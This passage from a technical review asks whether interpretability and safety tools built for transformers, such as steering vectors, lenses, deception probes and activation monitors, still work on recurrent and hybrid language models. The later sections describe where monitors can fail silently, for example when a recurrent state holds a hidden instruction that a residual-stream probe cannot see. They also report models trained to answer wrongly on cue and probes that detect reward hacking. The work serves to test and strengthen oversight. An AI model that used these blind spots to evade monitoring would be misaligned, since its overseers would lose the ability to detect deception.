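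Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba needs the first two features to mark where it should reset its state. This would fit the evidence that Mamba's write gates open unusually wide at boundary tokens, but they did not test whether either feature affects the gates. They attribute the third feature to the limited size of Mamba's state, which might force the model to combine unrelated formatting details.

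A simpler explanation for the mixed feature is the difference in dictionary size. Mamba's SAE had only 12,288 features, compared with 32,768 for Pythia's, so it may have had to combine several things into one feature even if the model represents them separately. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the larger Pythia dictionary gave each Mamba feature more possible matches, which may have inflated the match rate.

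Dictionary size can change comparisons of feature counts between architectures. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) withdrew an earlier comparison of 283 features with 170 because the SAEs had different dimensions. With matched SAEs, Mamba had 115 features that responded selectively to market conditions and the transformer had 20.

### Similar features and different computations

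Feature matching measures when features activate, but not how the models compute them. As with induction, Mamba may use a convolution and a recurrent state where a transformer uses attention heads, so two features could correlate perfectly even if different components produce them.

Matching activations also don't show how the rest of the model uses a feature. When Mohan and colleagues compared circuits, activations were much more similar than functions, which suggests that features with similar activations can have very different functions. Researchers could test whether a matched pair has the same function by removing the feature from each model and comparing how the predictions change.

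Numbers are a clear example of different architectures sharing a structure but not its function. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the vectors that models assign to the numbers 0 to 999 before any layer processes them. In every model it tested, including transformers, Mamba and Kimi Linear, these vectors contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The same periods appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

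A pattern that repeats every 10 numbers suggests a model represents the last digit. Fu and colleagues trained four kinds of model with about 300 million parameters on the same text, then trained linear probes to read the last digit from each number's vector. With the same optimiser, the probes were right about 75% of the time for the transformer, 73% for Gated DeltaNet and 82% for Mamba-2. For an LSTM, an older recurrent network, the probes did little better than the 10% expected by chance, although its repeating pattern was even stronger.

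The pattern measures how far apart the average vectors for the ten possible last digits are. A linear probe also needs the vectors for numbers with the same last digit to be close together, and in the LSTM they were so spread out that the groups overlapped. Adding residual connections, which give the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's, largely solved the problem. The residual stream may therefore matter more for this feature than the choice between attention and recurrence.

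Fu and colleagues also trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies of the numbers. The transformer still learned the repeating patterns, but probes could no longer read a number's last digit. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the patterns that the architectures share, but whether probes can read the last digit depends on the contexts in which numbers appear. Pythia and Mamba learned from the same text, so some of their matching features could also come from simple statistics of that text.

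### Evidence from larger models

The two SAE comparisons mostly used models with 70 to 160 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, studied models of up to 7 billion parameters, though without SAEs. They took 10,000 tokens and found the ten nearest neighbours of each token's vector in Pythia 1.4B and in Mamba 1.4B. Many of the neighbours were the same in both models, especially when the layers compared were at similar relative depths. Falcon 7B and FalconMamba 7B gave similar results.

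In the transformers, a single direction accounted for much of the variation among the vectors, while in the Mamba models the variation was spread more evenly across directions. In the hybrid Jamba2 3B, that direction became more dominant after each attention layer and less dominant over the following Mamba layers. Removing the strongest directions harmed probes about equally in both architectures, so the direction's dominance did not mean that it held more information about facts.

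Pythia's similarity to Mamba was already high after 5,000 training steps, about 4% of the total. This suggests that the comparison mainly captures structure that models learn early and may reveal little about abilities that develop later. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also note that their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the models use the shared structure in the same way.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on one transformer failed badly on another that differed only in its random seed, even when the two models had similar feature directions. Fitting a single rotation between the models' activations largely fixed this. Moving an SAE from a transformer to Mamba would require at least a similar mapping.

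In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked directly for differences between larger models. They used crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models together, and reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one model has. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in gpt-oss-20b. All three models are transformers with softmax attention, so these differences more likely come from training than from the kind of layer. Applying the same method to a large hybrid and a transformer trained on the same data would be a much better test of whether replacing attention changes the features a model learns.

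## Whether safety tools built for transformers still work

Mamba and transformers seem to learn many of the same features, which is encouraging for safety tools that look for features. But whether a tool still works also depends on which part of the model it uses. Some tools use attention weights or act on individual heads, many use the residual stream, and a few newer ones use the recurrent state.

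### Attention maps without softmax attention

Researchers use attention maps to explain which words influenced an answer and to choose heads to remove or patch. A purely recurrent model has no softmax weights to plot and no attention heads to edit. A hybrid model still has maps for its softmax layers, but they leave out everything the recurrent layers move between tokens. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers are recurrent.

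Ali and colleagues derived implicit attention weights for Mamba in an attempt to restore the missing maps. Mamba has far more maps than a transformer because every channel has its own. Mamba-130M has 36,864 (1,536 channels in each of 24 layers), while Pythia-160M has 144, one per attention head. Ali and colleagues therefore average over the channels in each layer. Averaging can hide a token's influence because implicit weights can be negative. If one channel gives a token a weight of 0.5 and another gives it −0.5, the average is zero even though both channels use the token.

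To follow influence through the whole network, they adapted a method called attention rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers:

$$\rho = \prod_{\lambda} \left(I + \bar{\alpha}^{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}^{\lambda}$ is the average map of layer $\lambda$, and the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the residual stream. Each row of $\rho$ estimates how much each input token influences one output. They also adapted an attribution method that uses gradients to focus on what matters for a particular answer.

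They compared these methods in a Mamba and a transformer that classify images. They blacked out each image bit by bit and measured average accuracy along the way. If an explanation is good, accuracy falls quickly when the most relevant parts are blacked out first and stays high when the least relevant parts are blacked out first. The last column is the difference between the two average accuracies.

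| Method | Model | Most relevant first (%) | Least relevant first (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average maps | Mamba | 17.3 | 34.0 | 16.8 |
| | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 20.1 |
| Rollout | Mamba | 18.8 | 41.9 | 23.1 |
| | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| Attribution | Mamba | 16.6 | 39.6 | 23.0 |
| | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 32.7 |

Mamba's low scores in the first column look good for two of the methods, but its scores are also lower in the second column, where lower is worse. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out areas. The difference between the two columns partly corrects for this sensitivity. By that measure, rollout works equally well in both models, while attribution works much better in the transformer.

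In language models, Mamba's short convolution can also make implicit weights point to the wrong token, as it can in induction. Researchers still find the maps useful for exploration. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used them to look for first-token sinks. But an auditor shouldn't treat a high implicit weight as proof that the model used that particular word.

### Steering vectors

Recurrent layers add their output to a residual stream just as attention layers do, so tools that use the residual stream can be applied to both. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three of these tools on Mamba and RWKV.

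The first was the steering vector, a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. Paulo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a "survival instinct". Each question appeared once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the opposite answer. The steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the difference between the average activations at the answer letter:

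$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{opposite}]$$

They multiplied this vector by a number between about −3 and 3 and added it while the model answered new questions. The cleanest comparison is between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). It had little or no effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. In a second pair, steering changed some behaviours less in RWKV-v5 7B than in Llama 2 7B, but its effects in RWKV were more consistent as the multiplier changed.

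Steering therefore works modestly in recurrent models, with some of the same weaknesses as in transformers. The figures may somewhat overstate the effect, because they come from whichever layer gave the largest effect at each steering strength. Weak control of refusal matters more for safety than the small difference between the architectures.

### Steering through the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues also computed the same difference from the models' recurrent states and added it to those states, which steered both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but much less than the sum of the two effects. This is probably because changing the residual stream already changes what the layers write to their states.

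A single edit to a recurrent model's state can steer its output. Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV-v5 7B for a story about dogs. Just before the response, they added to its state half the difference between its state after "Use French." and its state after "Write in English.", and the model wrote the story in French. Ordinary steering adds a vector at every token, whereas here the recurrence carried the change forward. Consistent with this, Afendulev and colleagues later found that a hybrid model's recurrent state carries most of the effect of a language instruction.

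The story doesn't show how long such an edit lasts. At a decay factor of 0.99 per token, only 37% of the added vector would remain after 100 tokens, but by then the French text itself would make the model more likely to continue in French. The stories are also individual examples, with no success rate reported.

### Reading predictions from middle layers

A lens converts the residual stream at a middle layer into a prediction of the next token. This could help an auditor notice that a model was heading for one answer before it wrote another. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to the middle layer directly. The tuned lens first applies a correction trained for that layer:

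$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)\, W_U$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ so that the prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, which turns a vector into a score for every token.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and for RWKV-v4 3B. As in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. Mamba's lenses were worse than those of Pythia and RWKV at the same relative depth, but recurrence may not be the cause. Paulo and colleagues suspect that Mamba's lenses did worse because the model uses the same matrix for its input and output tokens, which makes early layers decode to the token the model has just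 read.

The tuned lens only requires each layer to add its output to one running sum, so it will probably work on most hybrids. Kimi K3's attention residuals don't meet this requirement, so a lens trained on one layer's input may miss information that the next layer can still access.

### Recovering answers that a model doesn't give

The test closest to deception detection used models trained to give wrong answers on cue. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B on eleven yes-or-no tasks, with a separate model for each task. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict the correct answer, using only easy questions with Alice, and tested the probes on hard questions with Bob.

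The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The test used only questions where Alice and Bob disagree, so 1 means the probe follows the truth, 0 means it follows Bob's errors, and 0.5 is chance. The table also shows a second test, in which a detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's without having seen any of Bob's.

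| Type of probe | Correct answer, Mamba | Correct answer, BTLM | Detecting Bob, Mamba | Detecting Bob, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

(The paper's summary gives 0.52 for BTLM with contrast pairs, but the scores for the eleven tasks average 0.71.)

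The probes recovered correct answers slightly better in Mamba, and the detector worked slightly better in the transformer, but the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

Some of the averaged tasks don't test hidden knowledge well. Paulo and colleagues also scored the models' own answers to Bob's hard questions. If those scores use the same scale as the probes', Mamba still gave mostly correct answers about capital cities (0.91) and science (0.89), so the probes had little hidden knowledge to recover there. Its answers were mostly wrong on book authors (0.21), addition (0.31) and subtraction (0.21). On these three tasks, the difference-of-means probe scored 0.82, 0.73 and 0.68 in Mamba, compared with 0.76, 0.77 and 0.64 in BTLM. The main result therefore holds on the tasks that best test hidden knowledge.

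This is good evidence that a residual-stream probe can work without attention. But a model that makes errors whenever it sees the name "Bob" is much simpler than one that deceives to achieve a goal. Paulo and colleagues also left out StripedHyena, an early hybrid, because it contained attention, so their results don't cover the hybrid models that companies now build.

### Scaling Mamba's activations

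Mohan and colleagues steered Mamba by multiplying some of its activations to improve its general performance, rather than adding a direction for a particular behaviour. They used implicit attention maps to combine the hidden states of a text into one vector, then looked for the "subspaces" of that vector that varied most with Mamba's step size. In Mamba-130M, they focused on layer 20. Removing it changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, hundreds of times more than removing either neighbouring layer.

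Scores rose by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. Mohan and colleagues chose the multipliers using general text and didn't adjust them for each benchmark. The table shows average scores from a separate comparison on two sets of long-context tests.

| Model | RULER, before | RULER, steered | Long Range Arena, before | Long Range Arena, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 72.6 | 78.3 | 52.0 | 60.9 |
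| Mamba-1.4B | 84.2 | 86.2 | 56.1 | 63.6 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 85.1 | 86.8 | 65.6 | 67.5 |

The gains are mostly smaller in the largest model. The texts were also short for long-context tests, at 1,000 tokens for RULER and 100 for Long Range Arena.

Mohan and colleagues selected most of the subspaces, which doesn't support their description of the cause as a bottleneck of a few. Of 768 subspaces, 668 passed the test for sensitivity to the step size. They multiplied 435 of these by 5 and another 155 by 2, so the intervention changed 77% of the total.

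The control experiment is also less favourable than the averages. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, Mamba scored 72.5% both without steering and with the selected subspaces steered. Steering random subspaces lowered the score to 67.0%, and steering all subspaces equally lowered it to 61.5%. The selection therefore avoided harm in this test but brought no gain, although Mohan and colleagues report their largest improvement on the same benchmark. A more basic limitation for safety is that making a model generally more capable doesn't control what it does with its capabilities.

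### Detecting a signal and locating a mechanism

Paulo and colleagues conclude that the tools they tested largely work on recurrent models without modification. Jiang and Zhang cite that work but urge caution, because the heads a probe picks out may not be the only ones responsible for a behaviour, as they found for Mamba-2's state sink.

A high similarity score between responses doesn't necessarily mean that heads have the same function. Many Mamba-2 heads respond to both the start token and line breaks, and the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.9, but a matched comparison also gave 0.82 to 0.86. Removing these heads also had different effects from removing the start-token specialists.

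The two papers use the word "probe" for different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Paulo and colleagues trained classifiers to find out what information the residual stream contains. Jiang and Zhang ranked heads by how far their gates open, to locate a computation. An alarm needs only a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour, wherever the computation happens. Deleting a dangerous capability, or certifying that it is gone, requires finding every part of the model that can produce it. The evidence that safety tools transfer to recurrent models is fairly good for alarms and weak for deletion or certification.

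*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability published in November, similarly reports that researchers have adapted steering, lenses, knowledge editing and circuit analysis to recurrent models "with varying success". How recurrent states store information and how to trace causes through their updates are still open questions.

### The monitors companies use

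These questions are more urgent now that companies rely on activations to monitor their models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring system, followed by a model that reviews the activity and an agent that investigates it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating on its task.

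Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, as Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This leaves less for a monitor of written text to catch.

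These companies mostly don't disclose the architectures of their closed models, so outsiders can't tell whether the monitors run on ordinary transformers, hybrids or something else. There seem to be no published tests of deception probes or monitors on hybrid models. The best evidence is indirect. Probes work on pure Mamba, and probes for simpler information, such as an item's place in a list, work on transformers with sliding windows. Hybrids combine similar parts, so a well-trained probe will probably find useful signals in them too, but nobody has shown how many cases it would miss.

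One approach avoids the problem by probing a different model from the one that acts. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes probes trained on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, while it processed records of other AI agents' actions. On records from Google's Gemini, a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. This approach requires no knowledge of Gemini's architecture. But it can detect only deception that leaves some trace in the record, so it lacks the main advantage of looking inside the model that acted.

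### Revalidating a monitor

A developer who replaces a transformer with a hybrid should retrain the probes, since the two models have different residual streams, and then measure how many cases they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate. AUROC alone is not enough, because a change of architecture could make a monitor much less useful while hardly changing its AUROC. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the *AgentDecept* probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive records. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%, and a million neutral turns would still produce 10,000 false alarms.

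The test should cover several kinds of deception separately. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models may represent different kinds of deception along different directions, so a probe could still detect false statements after the architecture changes but miss sabotage. The paper also introduces a probe that combines activations from every layer and token. Reading several layers may help with models that have attention residuals, such as Kimi K3.

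Barez and colleagues warn that monitors based on activations can also fail silently. A probe that has lost its signal gives low scores, just as it would if the model were behaving well. Pruning can weaken the link between an explanation and a model's answers without much loss of accuracy, so benchmark scores won't necessarily reveal the problem either. Barez and colleagues recommend checking such tools continuously on live data and combining them with safeguards based on the model's behaviour.

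To test whether a probe has found something the model uses, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the residual stream and check whether the behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the probe may still be useful for monitoring, but further training could erase the signal without making the model safer. These tests need extra care in models with expert layers, which activate only some of their feed-forward networks for each token. Barez and colleagues point out that a patch can change which experts run later, so its effect may come partly from the new choice of experts.

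### Information in the recurrent state

A monitor of the residual stream could also miss information that a hybrid keeps in its recurrent state. In a softmax layer, each key and value comes from a vector that the monitor could have checked when the model processed that token. A recurrent state can accumulate information over many tokens. For example, it could count how many times a phrase has appeared, and no single token's vector would contain that count until the layer read it out. The monitor might then detect nothing unusual until the model acts on the count.

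Developers can test for this with the kind of state patching Zeng and colleagues used. They would run one prompt with a hidden instruction and one without, then copy the recurrent state from the first into the second just before the response. If the model follows the instruction, the state carried it. Developers would then check whether the monitor raises an alarm before the model writes anything harmful. The French story suggests this test is practical, since a single change to the state altered the whole response.

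Monitoring the state directly is possible but takes a lot of computation and memory. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) used linear probes on the state to study how Mamba models look up numbers in a phone book. Each layer's state had 1,048,576 entries and each probe had 20 outputs, so one probe needed about 21 million weights. On a residual stream with 4,096 entries, the same kind of probe would need about 82,000. The states were so large that the researchers trained the probes while the model was running instead of saving the states to disk.

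A smaller probe could use the state as the layer does, multiplying it by one learned query and comparing the result with one learned direction. For a 128 × 128 state like those in Kimi K3, this takes 256 weights per head instead of 16,384. The probe would detect whether a particular kind of key is linked to a particular kind of value, but it could miss information spread over many associations.
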